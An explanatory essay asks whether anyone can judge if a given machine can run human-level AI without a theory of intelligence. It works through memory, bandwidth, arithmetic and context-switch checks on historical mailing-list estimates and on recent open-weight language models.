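# Can the feasibility of human-level AI on given hardware be judged without knowing how intelligence works?

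## What must be known to say that a machine can run a human-level AI?

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do the range of intellectual work a person can, about as well and at a useful speed. People disagree about how to build one, how close today's systems come, and whether anyone can tell if a given computer, with known processors and memory, is powerful enough to run one. Some programmers consider this last question ordinary engineering. Others hold that nobody can answer it without a theory of intelligence that explains why certain workings make a system intelligent and lets people predict which designs will be intelligent.

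The dispute ran for a decade on three internet mailing lists, Extropians, AGI and SL4. On Extropians, Brown (1999) and Leitl (1999), in messages titled *Software/Hardware Architectures*, disagreed about how much overhead a computer incurs when it runs many small tasks at once. On the AGI list, participants argued in 2008 about what $33,000 of hardware could support. Forecasters care because, as Grace (2015) argues, human-level AI is disproportionately likely to arrive when hardware reaches human level. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, adds that the answer bears on whether governments could monitor such systems, whether an early one could survive without human industry, whether AGI is feasible at all, and how much idle hardware would already be available for it to use.

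The engineering view starts from the fact that a processor takes the same time to do a multiplication whatever the result is used for. So anyone who has an AI's architecture (the specification of what it stores, what it computes, in what order, and which parts exchange data) can calculate the operations, memory and messages it needs each second. They can then compare each requirement with the machine's known speeds, minus whatever the operating system uses. If the machine meets every requirement, it can run the design. This resource check does not require knowing why the design is intelligent, or even whether it is.

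The objection starts from that last admission. Operations can be counted only for a specified program, not for "a human-level AI" in general, so whoever does the check has to choose the program. Someone who pictures a mind as a few large modules exchanging occasional messages may approve a machine, while someone who pictures millions of tiny parts in constant contact may reject it, even though both have done the arithmetic correctly. Choosing between them requires knowing which design would think, and on this view that knowledge is a theory of intelligence, assumed before the counting began.

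### Three claims

Both sides have a point, because "this machine can run a human-level AI" and its denial blur three different claims:

- A: This design runs on this machine at the required speed.
- B: Some human-level design runs on this machine at the required speed.
- C: No human-level design runs on this machine at the required speed.

Let R(D, M, s) mean that design D runs on machine M at speed s, and let H(D) mean that D is human-level. Then A is R(D, M, s) for one named D, and does not involve H. B is that there exists a D with both H(D) and R(D, M, s). C is that for every D, if H(D), then not R(D, M, s). C is the negation of B, so for any given machine and speed one of them is true, though perhaps nobody can prove either.

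Engineers routinely establish claims of type A. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, gave equations for the speed of large language models "whose inputs are model structure and hardware specifications". Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, built a similar calculation and compared its results with the speeds of commercial services. He looked at two versions of Llama 3, one with 8 billion parameters (the stored numbers that training adjusts) and one with 70 billion. The fastest provider, excluding Groq, which runs models on chips of its own design, served the smaller version at about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second and the larger at about 150. Both speeds were within about a factor of two of the maximum that even a crude early version of his calculation allowed. The formulas contain no term for intelligence, so the predicted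 speed would be the same for a network of the same shape that was filled with random numbers and produced gibberish.

These networks, however, are unusually easy to check because they read their memory in a regular, predictable order. Davies and colleagues rely on this when they assume that data arrives before the processor needs it. If a design runs different parts depending on what it is processing, the specification has to include how often each part runs, and that may be a guess when the design exists only on paper.

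The fact that a design fits a machine shows that the machine can run a human-level AI only if the design is human-level. This second premise is usually the less certain of the two, and calculating whether the design fits does not establish it. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 90% sure that a design fits a machine and 10% sure that the design, once running, would do a person's intellectual work. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that the design both fits and is human-level is 9%. Rechecking the calculation until they are 99% sure of the fit raises that chance to only 9.9%. It might still be likely that the machine can run a human-level AI, since some quite different design might fit.

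A theory of intelligence would support the premise, and so would building the system and testing it on the work that people do. Testing requires no theory, but it does require a finished system and a machine that already runs it, so it can't be used to judge a design that exists only on paper. Estimates from the human brain start instead from something that everyone agrees is human-level, but we don't have its specification.

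C is a different kind of claim, because it covers every design, including those that nobody has thought of. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* describes what it would take to settle such claims in general. It calls for a discipline like the one that tells nuclear engineers how much uranium they can safely put in one place. This discipline would provide a function that takes an architecture, a time, an arithmetic speed and an amount of memory, and returns whether a computer with these resources could become an AGI. A "no" would have to hold for every program the computer could run. The paper gives confident answers only at the extremes, calling a single Commodore 64 (a 1980s home computer) "almost certainly safe" and the ten largest supercomputers almost certainly sufficient, and leaves open where the line between them lies. In computer science terms, a proof of B gives an upper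 bound, an amount of hardware shown to be enough, and a proof of C gives a lower bound, an amount below which no design can succeed. The gap between the two bounds can be enormous.

All three claims include the words "at the required speed" because, without a speed, storage is nearly the only constraint. A general-purpose computer with enough storage can eventually run any program. Brown (2000), in *Hofstadter Symposium*, accepted this but said a human-level AI that runs a million times slower than a person would be useless. At that rate, one second of human thought takes eleven and a half days, and an hour takes 114 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Brown was answering, thought such a system would do "a great deal of good" because it could slowly rewrite its own code or move to next year's hardware, and its makers would know that they had solved the problem of intelligence. The two disagreed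 about which speed matters, though not necessarily about what any machine could do, so a verdict that omits the speed can be true by one man's standard and false by the other's. Byrnes avoids this problem by specifying at least 20% of human speed.

### What a failed check refutes

In September 2006 a television viewer wrote to the developers of ffmpeg, an open-source video program, about a high-definition broadcast that his computer could not play (Hickey 2006, *h264 playback performance*). The broadcast ran at 50 frames a second, which left 20 milliseconds to decode each frame. His 1.8 GHz Pentium-M processor needed about 33 milliseconds, so that decoder was too slow on that processor by a factor of about 1.65.

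Timing one decoder does not show how fast another would run on the same machine. The developers of dav1d, a decoder for the newer AV1 video format, compared it with an existing one, libaom, on a four-year-old Intel processor. *dav1d*, their account of the first release, reports that it ran on average 2.49 times as fast as libaom on the same clips, and 3.48 times as fast on one of them. By the time of *dav1d 0.5.0 release fastest*, it was three to five times as fast as libaom on desktop processors, and eight times as fast as Google's gav1. The gain came from better code. HWCooling's *AV2 video for everyone* credits hand-written assembly language with making AV1 playable even on relatively old processors. An improvement of that size would have more than covered the viewer's shortfall. Perhaps no decoder could have run fast enough on his Pentium, which lacked some of the instructions that dav1d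 uses, but timing one program could not show that.

For video decoding, the task alone is enough to rule out some machines. A 720p picture has 1280 by 720 pixels, so at 50 frames a second any decoder must deliver about 46 million pixels each second, and a machine that cannot write pixels that fast will fail with every decoder. This is an argument of type C, though the minimum it sets is far below what real decoders need. It works because the video format specifies exactly what the output must be, and intellectual work has no such specification.

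The same thing happens with proposed minds. In a November 2009 message on SL4, quoted in *The Jaguar Supercomputer* (Luke 2009), Matt Mahoney compared a brain-sized network with Jaguar, then a leading supercomputer. The network had 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections. Storing it as a full table of every neuron against every other would take 10¹⁰ terabytes, a million times the capacity of Jaguar's disks. But almost all of that table is zeros. A list of only the connections that exist takes 1,000 terabytes at one byte each, plus pointers to say which neurons they join, and Jaguar had 10,000 terabytes of disk. Someone who had considered only the full table would have rejected Jaguar, even though the list would fit on its disks.

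### The resources, and why the scarcest one sets the speed

Resource checks compare a few quantities. Arithmetic speed is the number of floating-point operations a processor performs per second, written FLOP/s, while FLOP alone means a total number of operations. Memory size is how many bytes the machine can hold, and memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second a processor can move to and from that memory. For the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, *All About Rooflines* in *How To Scale Your Model* gives an arithmetic speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second.

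Latency is the delay before one memory access, message or operation completes, however many others run in parallel. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, put a read from ordinary working memory at 10 to 100 nanoseconds and a read from a flash card at tens of thousands of nanoseconds. Communication is the traffic between processors, and it has its own bandwidth and latency. Erdil assumes that a message between neighbouring chips takes about a microsecond.

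A machine can have plenty of one resource and still run slowly because it is short of another. For example, when one H100 runs a model with 8 billion parameters for one user, with each parameter stored in two bytes, it must read all 16 gigabytes of parameters for every token. That takes 4.8 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The chip must also do about two operations per parameter, or 1.6 × 10¹⁰ in all, which takes 0.016 milliseconds. It can calculate with one batch of parameters while it fetches the next, so each token takes about as long as the slower job, which is reading. The model therefore writes about 210 tokens a second, and making the arithmetic ten times faster would not increase that rate.

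If T(math) and T(memory) are the times the two jobs would take alone, the real time lies between the larger of the two, if the jobs overlap perfectly, and their sum, if they don't overlap at all. The sum is at most twice the larger, so an engineer who considers only the scarcer resource is wrong by at most a factor of two, provided the hardware reaches its rated speeds.

Memory size is more of a minimum requirement. Davies and colleagues calculate that Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, needs at least 385 gigabytes of memory to serve even one user with a long document. A machine with less must fetch data from a slower source or fail to run the model. Communication delays add to the total time if the processors are idle while they wait. Adding hardware doesn't always help, because splitting a model across chips divides the memory reads and arithmetic among them but increases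 these delays. Erdil calculates that beyond a certain number of chips, each additional one makes the model slower.

Forecasts of human-level hardware usually count FLOP/s, but designs like these are limited by memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold. Ordinary processors have a similar imbalance. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) puts a modern one at about a trillion FLOP/s and 50 gigabytes per second, so it must do 20 operations for each byte it loads to reach its full arithmetic speed. A language model with half-byte parameters, writing one token at a time, requires only four operations per byte, which leaves four-fifths of the processor's arithmetic capacity unused.

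When an H100 processes about 300 tokens at once, for many users, it reuses each parameter so often that arithmetic, rather than bandwidth, becomes the limit. Diffusion models, which generate a whole output at once and then refine it, also strain arithmetic, according to Ma and Patterson. A forecaster therefore needs to know the AI's design and workload, as well as the machine's specifications, to tell which resource will be scarcest.

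### Running, training and discovering

Everything so far concerns running a finished system. Training, the computation that produces the system from data, takes far more, so a machine may be able to run a system that it could never have trained. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would occupy one H100 at its peak speed for nearly ten years. Producing one token with the finished model takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or a third of a millisecond on the same chip at that speed. Training and running also place different demands on the hardware. Training processes large amounts of data in parallel for weeks, so it needs high bandwidth between chips, whereas a running model has to respond within seconds and, as Ma and Patterson explain, is limited more by latency.

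Discovering how to build the system is also a separate problem, which checking a machine's resources does not address. Brown (1999), in *Human minds on Windows(?)*, doubted that anyone could write a real AI in any existing programming language without investing several billion dollars. His claim is about the cost of finding and writing the program, and it could be true even if the finished program would run on the computer under his desk.

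Forecasters most want to know how much time will separate having hardware that can run a human-level AI from discovering the software for it. Grace describes two extremes. The brain may use easy ideas that someone will find soon after the hardware becomes affordable, or it may depend on algorithmic secrets that only unimaginably large amounts of hardware could replace. In the second case, B might be true of a machine for decades while nobody had the software to run on it. Grace adds that if the world had clearly passed human-level hardware and no human-level AI had appeared, that would rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important. But someone would first have to establish B to know that the world had passed that point.

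## How is a known design checked against a machine's speeds?

A resource check takes four steps.

1. Choose a unit of thought and list what the design needs for each one: arithmetic operations, bytes read from memory, accesses to unpredictable places in memory, and messages between processors. For a language model the natural unit is one token. For a simulated network of neurons it is one update of every connection.
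2. List how much of each resource the machine supplies per second, after subtracting the share that system software uses.
3. Divide each demand by the matching supply. The result is the number of seconds that resource would take over one unit. Dividing again by the time allowed for the unit gives a ratio, and a ratio above 1 means too slow.
4. Take the worst ratio.

If the design needs Dᵢ of resource i per unit, the machine supplies Sᵢ per second, and each unit must finish within T seconds, the ratio is rᵢ = Dᵢ / (Sᵢ × T). Memory size needs a separate check of whether the data fits.

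If the largest ratio is above 1, this design is too slow on this machine. If it is below 1, the design may still be too slow, because the resources may have to take turns. With four resources, a largest ratio below 1/4 means the design is fast enough even if no two resources ever work at the same time. Between 1/4 and 1, whether it is fast enough depends on how much of the work overlaps.

The division is easy. Most mistakes are in the lists, where someone leaves out a resource or uses a speed that the machine reaches only under other conditions.

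### A graph on $850,000 of servers

In *What Sort of Hardware $33K and $850K Buys Today*, a post to the AGI mailing list, Porter (2008) described the hardware a research team could buy for those sums. He had in mind designs that store knowledge as a graph, a network of nodes joined by links. An active node passes some of its activation along its links to other nodes, which may pass it on again. The program reasons by following where the activation goes, a method called spreading activation.

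A server with four quad-core processors and 128 gigabytes of memory cost about $33,000. Twenty-four of them, with a fast network switch, came to about $850,000 (a heading in Porter's table misprints this as "$850 MILLION"). Porter estimated their speed from the time a processor waits for data at an arbitrary place in memory, which he took to be 50 nanoseconds. That allows 20 million accesses a second on each memory channel, the path between a processor and one section of its memory. He assumed processors that were about to go on sale, with four channels each, so a server would have 16 channels and make 320 million random accesses a second.

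Activating a node takes two accesses, one to read its current value and one to write the new value. One server can therefore make 160 million updates a second, and 24 servers can make about 3.8 billion.

Porter estimated the computation required from a rat's cortex, which has an area of about 6 square centimetres. At 100,000 neurons per square millimetre, that makes 6 × 10⁷ neurons. With 10,000 synapses (connections) each, they have 6 × 10¹¹ synapses in total, which gives 6 × 10¹¹ synapse activations a second if every neuron fires once a second. Porter concluded that his $850,000 system would run at about 1/200 of the rat's speed. The division actually gives 1/158, which is close enough for his purposes. At that speed, the machine would take more than two and a half minutes to simulate one second of rat activity.

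Porter did not calculate the ratio for arithmetic, but his figures are nearly enough to do so. He assumed 1.8 GHz processors, and the 24 servers have 384 cores in total. *Jaguar* (Bland, Kendall and colleagues, 2009) gives speeds for another processor of the period that work out to four operations per core per clock cycle. At that rate, the servers supply 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Each synapse activation takes a multiplication and an addition, so the rat needs 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

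Suppose also that the program scatters each node's links over all 24 servers, and that a firing node sends one message to each of the other 23. Each server that receives a message then updates every linked node it holds. At one firing a second, 6 × 10⁷ nodes would send about 1.4 billion messages a second, but Porter thought the network could carry only 200 million.

| Resource | Needed per second at rat speed | Supply of 24 servers per second | Ratio |
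|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP | 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP | 0.4 |
| Messages between servers | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁸ | 7 |
| Random memory updates | 6 × 10¹¹ | 3.8 × 10⁹ | 158 |

Porter probably underestimated the network's capacity. His figure is based on 42.3 million 16-byte messages a second per server, but a link of 20 gigabits a second could carry about 156 million. Correcting this lowers the ratio for messages to about 2, which does not change the conclusion.

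This machine has twice the FLOP/s that the design needs, so a check of FLOP/s alone would have approved it. It is still too slow by a factor of 158 because of how a program reads a graph from memory. Memory modules are fast when a processor reads one address after another. The modules that Bland and colleagues describe each deliver about 6.4 gigabytes a second when read in sequence, which is 320 bytes in the 50 nanoseconds that one random access takes. A program that spreads activation needs only a few bytes from each place before it has to read from another. It can't easily request the data early, because it learns which node comes next only by reading the current node's links.

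Processors have a small, fast memory called a cache, which helps programs that use the same data repeatedly. Porter estimated that the caches in one server could handle up to 4 billion accesses a second, over 12 times as many as its main memory. But the caches hold 32 megabytes, and the graph may fill 128 gigabytes. Unless activation stays within a few small regions of the graph, nearly every access has to go to main memory.

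The 158-fold shortfall could be larger or smaller. Porter warned that some of his estimates might be two to five times too high, which would make the shortfall as large as 790-fold. He also said that overlapping several accesses on one channel might help, though he didn't know by how much. Processors of this kind fetch memory in blocks of 64 bytes, so a channel that carries 6.4 gigabytes a second can carry at most 100 million blocks a second. That is five times Porter's 20 million, so even perfect overlapping would leave the machine about 30 times too slow.

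The margin is narrower for memory size. The 24 servers have 3 terabytes, or 5 bytes per synapse, which is just enough for a four-byte address and a one-byte strength. Porter suspected that a graph would need 10 to 100 bytes per link, in which case the rat's brain would not fit in memory.

The calculation's weakness is that it took the required speed from an animal and the available speed from a machine, and used the design only to determine the type of memory access. Porter knew this. He expected an AGI program to need fewer activations for the same result, because it would work at a more abstract level than most of a rat's brain does, with words for example. He didn't estimate how many fewer, and nobody could have without a more detailed design. He did establish that a graph program making 6 × 10¹¹ scattered updates a second would not run at full speed on those servers. He also considered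 organising the same updates so that the processors read memory in order, which changes the result a great deal.

### A brain-sized network on Jaguar

In his exchange with Luke, Matt Mahoney estimated speed as well as memory when he compared a brain-sized network with Jaguar. The network had 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections, and he allowed four bytes per connection, so the list of connections takes 4,000 terabytes. That is slightly low, because a four-byte number can distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons. Five bytes for the address and one for the strength would bring the total to 6,000 terabytes. Jaguar's disks could hold the 4,000-terabyte list, but its working memory was 299 terabytes, less than a thirteenth of what the list needed.

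Mahoney wanted to update every connection every few tens of milliseconds. He too assumed that a random access takes 50 nanoseconds, and concluded that one update of the network would take 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, which is a billion times too slow.

Mahoney also gave Jaguar's memory bandwidth as 478 gigabytes a second. That is very low for 37,376 processors, at less than 13 megabytes a second each. Bland and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where Jaguar stood, put the bandwidth of one node (two processors and their memory) at 25.6 gigabytes a second. The part of Jaguar that Mahoney described had 18,688 nodes, which gives a total of about 478,000 gigabytes, or 478 terabytes, a second. The digits match, so the unit must be wrong in Mahoney's account or on the page he used. The laboratory listed 578 terabytes a second for the whole of Jaguar, including an older section with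 another 7,832 nodes, which is consistent with this.

Bland and colleagues described Jaguar before six-core processors replaced its four-core ones. But Mahoney's message lists the same number of processors and the same type of memory, so the bandwidth should not have changed.

The slip changes any result based on the figure by a factor of a thousand. If the machine could hold the whole list in memory and read it from end to end, one update would take 2.3 hours at 478 gigabytes a second and 8.4 seconds at 478 terabytes a second. Mahoney didn't use that figure. He got 10⁸ seconds by multiplying 10¹⁵ connections by 50 nanoseconds and rounding up, which assumes that Jaguar could make only one memory access at a time. But each node had four memory modules. If all 75,000 modules made random accesses at Porter's rate of 20 million a second each, the update would take about 11 minutes.

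| How the machine gets at the connections | Time for one update | Times too slow, if 50 milliseconds is required |
|---|---|---|
| One random access at a time (Mahoney) | 5 × 10⁷ seconds (19 months) | 1,000,000,000 |
| In order, at 478 gigabytes a second | 2.3 hours | 170,000 |
| Random accesses on every module at once | 11 minutes | 13,000 |
| In order, at 478 terabytes a second | 8.4 seconds | 170 |

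None of these times is right for Jaguar, because its memory could hold only about 300 of the 4,000 terabytes. It would have had to read the other 3,700 from disk for every update. Bland and colleagues give a disk bandwidth of 240 gigabytes a second, so the reads would take more than four hours. Mahoney's calculation left out disk bandwidth, which is the tightest limit here.

The table does apply to a bigger machine built from several Jaguars. Fourteen of them could hold the list and, with 14 times the bandwidth of one, could read it in 0.6 seconds. Reading it in 50 milliseconds would require about 170 Jaguars.

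To update a connection, the program needs the connection's strength and the current activity of the neuron it comes from. The strengths can be stored in order in a long list, but the neurons they refer to are scattered across the machine. Even a program that reads the list in order therefore makes a random access for each entry, so its running time would be closer to the 11-minute figure than to the 8.4-second one.

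Mahoney therefore changed the design. Neurons mostly connect to others nearby, so he divided the brain into a million cubes, each one millimetre across, and gave each cube its own processor. A cube has 10⁵ neurons and 10⁹ connections. The processor stores the connections in a table with a row and a column for each neuron, so nine in ten of its 10¹⁰ entries are zeros. This wastes memory and arithmetic, but the processor can read the table in order, and the activity of the 10⁵ neurons, at one byte each, takes only about 100 kilobytes and fits in the cache. For traffic between cubes, Mahoney allowed each cube a million inputs and outputs at 10 to 100 bits a second each. That comes to at most 12.5 megabytes a second, well below the 2 gigabytes a second that a Jaguar node could send.

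Mahoney estimated that this would take "a million off the shelf processors or a few hundred Jaguars". The second figure is much larger, since a million of Jaguar's own processors would make only 27 Jaguars. It is also better supported. At one byte per entry, the million tables fill 10,000 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 34 Jaguars. With an update every 50 milliseconds and two operations per entry, the arithmetic needs about 170 Jaguars, and reading the tables 20 times a second needs about 420. Bandwidth is again the tightest limit, and it is consistent with his estimate of a few hundred, although he seems to have reached that estimate by counting operations.

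All of this depends on how many bytes a connection takes. Mahoney told Luke that recording what a particular brain knows would take at least 10⁹ bits, based on Thomas Landauer's estimate of human long-term memory, or 10¹⁵ bits, based on the number of synapses. The smaller figure is 125 megabytes, which a cheap phone can hold, and the larger is 125 terabytes, which Jaguar could have held in memory. But a program needs its data in a form it can use quickly, which can take more space than the information itself. Mahoney's own tables take up 80 times the larger figure.

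### A trillion-parameter model on eight chips

Porter and Mahoney had to guess at their designs, but anyone can look up the design of a language model whose weights (the trained parameters) are published. One example is Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral previewed in early October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company released the weights for download on 29 October, and it now lists the model as open-weight in its documentation.

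Mistral Large 4 has about 1,050 billion parameters, but it uses only a fraction of them for each token. It is a mixture of experts, which means that it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few at each step. In this case it chooses four of 128, plus one that is always active. menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* puts the active parameters at 52 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gave 49 to 52 billion for the preview.

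We assume that it runs on eight Nvidia H200s. *Mistral Medium 3.5 (128B Dense, 256K)*, a guide from the hardware rental service Clore.ai, lists this chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. Its memory bandwidth is usually quoted as 4.8 terabytes a second. We also assume that bandwidth, one byte per parameter, and the same arithmetic speed as the H100, whose processor the H200 shares.

| Resource | Demand | Supply of eight chips | Result |
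|---|---|---|---|
| Memory size | 1,050 GB | 1,128 GB | Fits, with 78 GB left |
| Memory bandwidth | 52 GB per token | 38.4 TB per second | 740 tokens per second |
| Arithmetic | 1.04 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second | 150,000 tokens per second |

With 49 billion active parameters, bandwidth would limit the chips to about 780 tokens a second. At that rate, a single user's conversation would use about half of one percent of their arithmetic capacity. That capacity is measured for calculations on one-byte numbers, which these chips do twice as fast as calculations on two-byte numbers.

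The same division works for any model whose size is known. Tom's Hardware lists several Chinese open-weight models alongside Mistral's. The results for three of them, at one byte per parameter on the same eight chips, are as follows.

| Model | Parameters, total and active | Fits in 1,128 GB? | Limit from bandwidth, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion, 18 billion | Yes | 2,100 |
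| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,000 billion, 42 billion | Yes | 910 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion, 104 billion | No | 370, if it fitted |

All three scored higher than the Mistral preview on the general index of abilities that Tom's Hardware reports, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so with less than a third of the parameters.

Mistral Large 4 might not fit in memory, because the margin is small. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that a version compressed to four bits per parameter takes about 610 gigabytes, but its 1,050 billion parameters should take only 525 at half a byte each. Compressed files often keep some parameters at higher precision and store extra numbers for converting the rest. If a version with one byte per parameter had the same 85 gigabytes of extras, it would need 1,135 gigabytes, 7 more than the machine has. But people do run models of this size on this hardware. vLLM is a widely used program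 for running language models, and its developers' guide *inclusionAI/Ring-1T-FP8* gives instructions for running a one-byte model with about a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on eight H200s.

Those instructions limit the model to 65,536 tokens of text at a time, while Mistral advertises a million for Large 4. A language model stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation, and these must fit in the memory left over after the weights are loaded. It also has to reread many of them for each new token, so the 740 figure drops in a long conversation.

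The figure of 740 also leaves out other things that slow the machine down. The chips have to exchange partial results many times for each token, system software takes time, and real programs don't reach the full rated bandwidth. The figure assumes that all eight chips read at once, which they do if each expert is split across all of them, but not if each chip holds different experts and most chips have nothing to do for a given token. A small model can raise the speed by guessing the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass through its weights, so it sometimes produces several tokens for one reading. Mixtures of experts gain less from this, because different tokens use different experts.

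Measured speeds are much lower. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI services, timed Mistral's previous large model, Mistral Large 3, at 138 tokens a second from Amazon, 84 from Mistral and 69 from Microsoft's Azure. The model has 41 billion active parameters, so its limit on the same eight H200s would be about 940 tokens a second. The services reached 7 to 15% of that. This isn't a fair test of the calculation, because nobody has published which chips the services used or how many customers those chips were serving at once.

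The number of customers matters because the chips can get from 740 tokens a second to near 150,000 only by processing tokens for many people together. But different people's tokens use different experts, so a batch of about 200 tokens uses nearly all of them, and the chips must read nearly all 1,050 gigabytes. That takes 27 milliseconds, so each person gets at most 37 tokens a second. Reaching 150,000 in total would then take a batch of about 4,100 conversations, and the 78 gigabytes of free memory would leave each with 19 megabytes for its intermediate results, probably enough for only a short exchange. Memory would therefore limit this machine well before arithmetic did. This is why vendors give both the total speed and the speed per user. NVIDIA claims over 5 million tokens a second per megawatt for Mistral Large 3 on one of its newer systems, at 40 tokens a second for each user.

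An earlier estimate shows how far off arithmetic alone can be. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), Boaz Barak calculated that a dollar of time on an Nvidia A100 should produce a million tokens from a trillion-parameter model. After looking at real systems, he cut this by a factor of 100. Some of his evidence was weak, because he counted each passage in test results for BERT, an older model that processes a whole passage at once, as a single token. But he also cited an estimate that GPT-3 produced 18,000 tokens per chip per hour, when his arithmetic had predicted about 5 million.

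Speech and reading speeds indicate how fast a system has to be to keep up with a person. Boaz puts ordinary speech at about 150 words, or 200 tokens, a minute, which is 3.3 tokens a second. If people read silently at around 240 words a minute, a common estimate for English, they take in about 5.3 tokens a second. Mistral Large 4's limit of 740 tokens a second is more than 200 times the speed of speech and about 140 times the speed of reading. Even the slowest service that Artificial Analysis timed for the older model wrote 20 times as fast as people talk.

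Talking speed is a low standard because people think more than they say, and a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Boaz allowed for this, and for having the system try each problem many times and keep the best attempt. He estimated that simulating a person would take 10⁵ to 10⁶ tokens an hour, or 28 to 280 a second. The limit of 740 tokens a second is about 2.6 times the top of that range, and the older model's measured speeds fall within it. Separate attempts can also run in parallel, so one stream doesn't have to produce all the tokens. On these figures, eight chips would probably be fast enough to produce one person's worth of tokens, if Mistral Large 4's tokens were as good as a person's.

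## How much speed is lost to the operating system and to messages?

The calculations for Porter's servers and Mahoney's Jaguar assumed that the processors spend all their time running the design. In practice an operating system shares each processor among several tasks and carries messages between them. If a design has many small parts, this overhead can take up most of the machine's time.

In a context switch, the operating system saves one task's state and loads another's. *SleepWalk* (2025), a paper on attacks that exploit these switches, lists the steps. The kernel, the core of the operating system, writes the current task's registers (the few values the processor is working on) to memory and loads those of the next task. The processor discards the instructions it had fetched in advance for the old task, and may also have to clear its record of where the old task's data sits in memory.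 The new task runs slowly at first because the caches still hold the old task's data.

A message from one process (a running program with its own protected memory) to another usually requires the kernel too. The sender calls the kernel, which copies the message and marks the receiver as ready to run. If the two share a processor, the kernel must switch to the receiver so it can read the message, then back to the sender so it can use the reply. Two parts of the same program can call each other directly in a few nanoseconds. A design with thousands of tiny parts, each in its own process, therefore requires a switch almost every time one part needs something from another.

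### Leitl and Brown, July 1999

The argument on the Extropians list was partly about a machine Leitl wanted to build. In *Human minds on Windows(?)*, Leitl (1999) proposed wiring about 4,000 signal-processing chips into a lattice. Each chip would have half a megabyte of memory and an operating system of 4 to 16 kilobytes. He put the machine's peak speed at 2.4 trillion FLOP/s and its price at $100,000 to $500,000, and thought it could run an upload (a simulated copy of the nervous system) of a nematode worm or even a fruit fly. But he couldn't see how anyone would get Excel to run on it, because little software was made of small objects that pass messages.

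Brown replied that Microsoft had written all its applications that way since the mid-1990s. Leitl didn't believe it. He meant several thousand objects of a few kilobytes each, sending a message every few hundred instructions. A PC would have to run them in turn, switching between them about every microsecond, which he said would make it hopelessly slow. Brown answered that Microsoft's software switched only every millisecond or two. He said that objects 10 to 100 times as big, communicating about a tenth as often, did exactly the same thing.

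Brown and Leitl were using "object" in different senses. Brown pointed out that every cell in an Excel spreadsheet was an object. But cells in one program can call each other without the kernel's help, so a spreadsheet can have a million of them and still switch only every millisecond. Leitl's objects run independently, and the sender of a message may carry on without waiting for the reply. This difference may also explain why Brown's figures don't match. Switching a tenth as often as every microsecond means switching every 10 microseconds, which is still a hundred times as often as every millisecond.

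Leitl wanted context switches only to imitate a parallel machine on a single processor. He wrote that with a thousand processors, a program would almost never switch, because each object could have its own processor. Brown thought overhead could easily use up all of a tiny processor's resources. He added that putting objects on separate processors only replaced some of the switches with messages.

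Whether that is a good trade depends on how fast the messages are. Leitl wanted links with delays well below 10 nanoseconds and expected 15 from the next Alpha processor. An object that works for a microsecond and then waits 15 nanoseconds for a message loses 1.5% of its time, but if the message takes a microsecond, it loses half. With one object of a few kilobytes on each chip, his lattice would also leave about 99% of its memory empty, and filling it with more objects would bring back the switching.

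Neither man discussed whether a check like this needs a theory of how the mind works. Leitl came nearest in a message of 8 July, in which he doubted that "elegant models" could replace the brain's messy circuitry and suggested uploading a nematode to find out how much detail a simulation needs. That experiment could succeed without anyone understanding why the worm behaves as it does. In his last message, Brown claimed that "AI reasoning" consists of large objects that must constantly interact, and so needs a very different architecture from Leitl's. This is a claim about how an intelligent program would have to work, but he gave no argument for it. He did agree to reserve judgement on Leitl's machine until someone built one.

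### What a switch costs

The share of a processor's time that goes to the design is:

useful share = work time / (work time + switch time)

If switching between tasks takes 3 microseconds, a machine that runs each task for 0.3 microseconds at a time spends 9% of its time on useful work. Running each task for a millisecond at a time raises that to 99.7%. To reach 90%, each task must run for nine times as long as a switch takes.

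Measured switch times vary widely. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built from many small modules, gives 400 to 600 clock cycles for seL4, the minimal kernel underneath it. At 3 GHz, that is at most 0.2 microseconds. *A Scheduling-Aware Defense Against Prefetching-Based Side-Channel Attacks* (2024) reports a median of 3,766 "time units" for an unmodified kernel on an Intel processor. If a unit is one cycle at 3 GHz, that is about 1.3 microseconds.

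*Violet* (2026) timed switches between tasks by having five tasks pass a processor to one another for 30 seconds and dividing that time by the test's score. A switch took 0.16 microseconds when the operating system ran directly on the hardware and 31.04 microseconds when it ran in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer.

| Switch time | Useful share with 0.3 microseconds of work | With 1 microsecond | With 1 millisecond |
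|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 microseconds (directly on hardware) | 65% | 86% | 99.98% |
| 1.3 microseconds (Intel, unmodified kernel) | 19% | 43% | 99.9% |
| 3 microseconds (illustration) | 9% | 25% | 99.7% |
| 31.04 microseconds (virtual machine) | 1% | 3% | 97% |

Brown was right that switching every millisecond wastes little time, since even the virtual machine loses only 3%. Leitl was also right that switching every microsecond would waste more than half of an ordinary PC's time. But running Brown's larger objects for 10 microseconds at a time would raise the share of time the Intel machine spends on useful work from 43% to 88%, so he didn't need intervals close to a millisecond.

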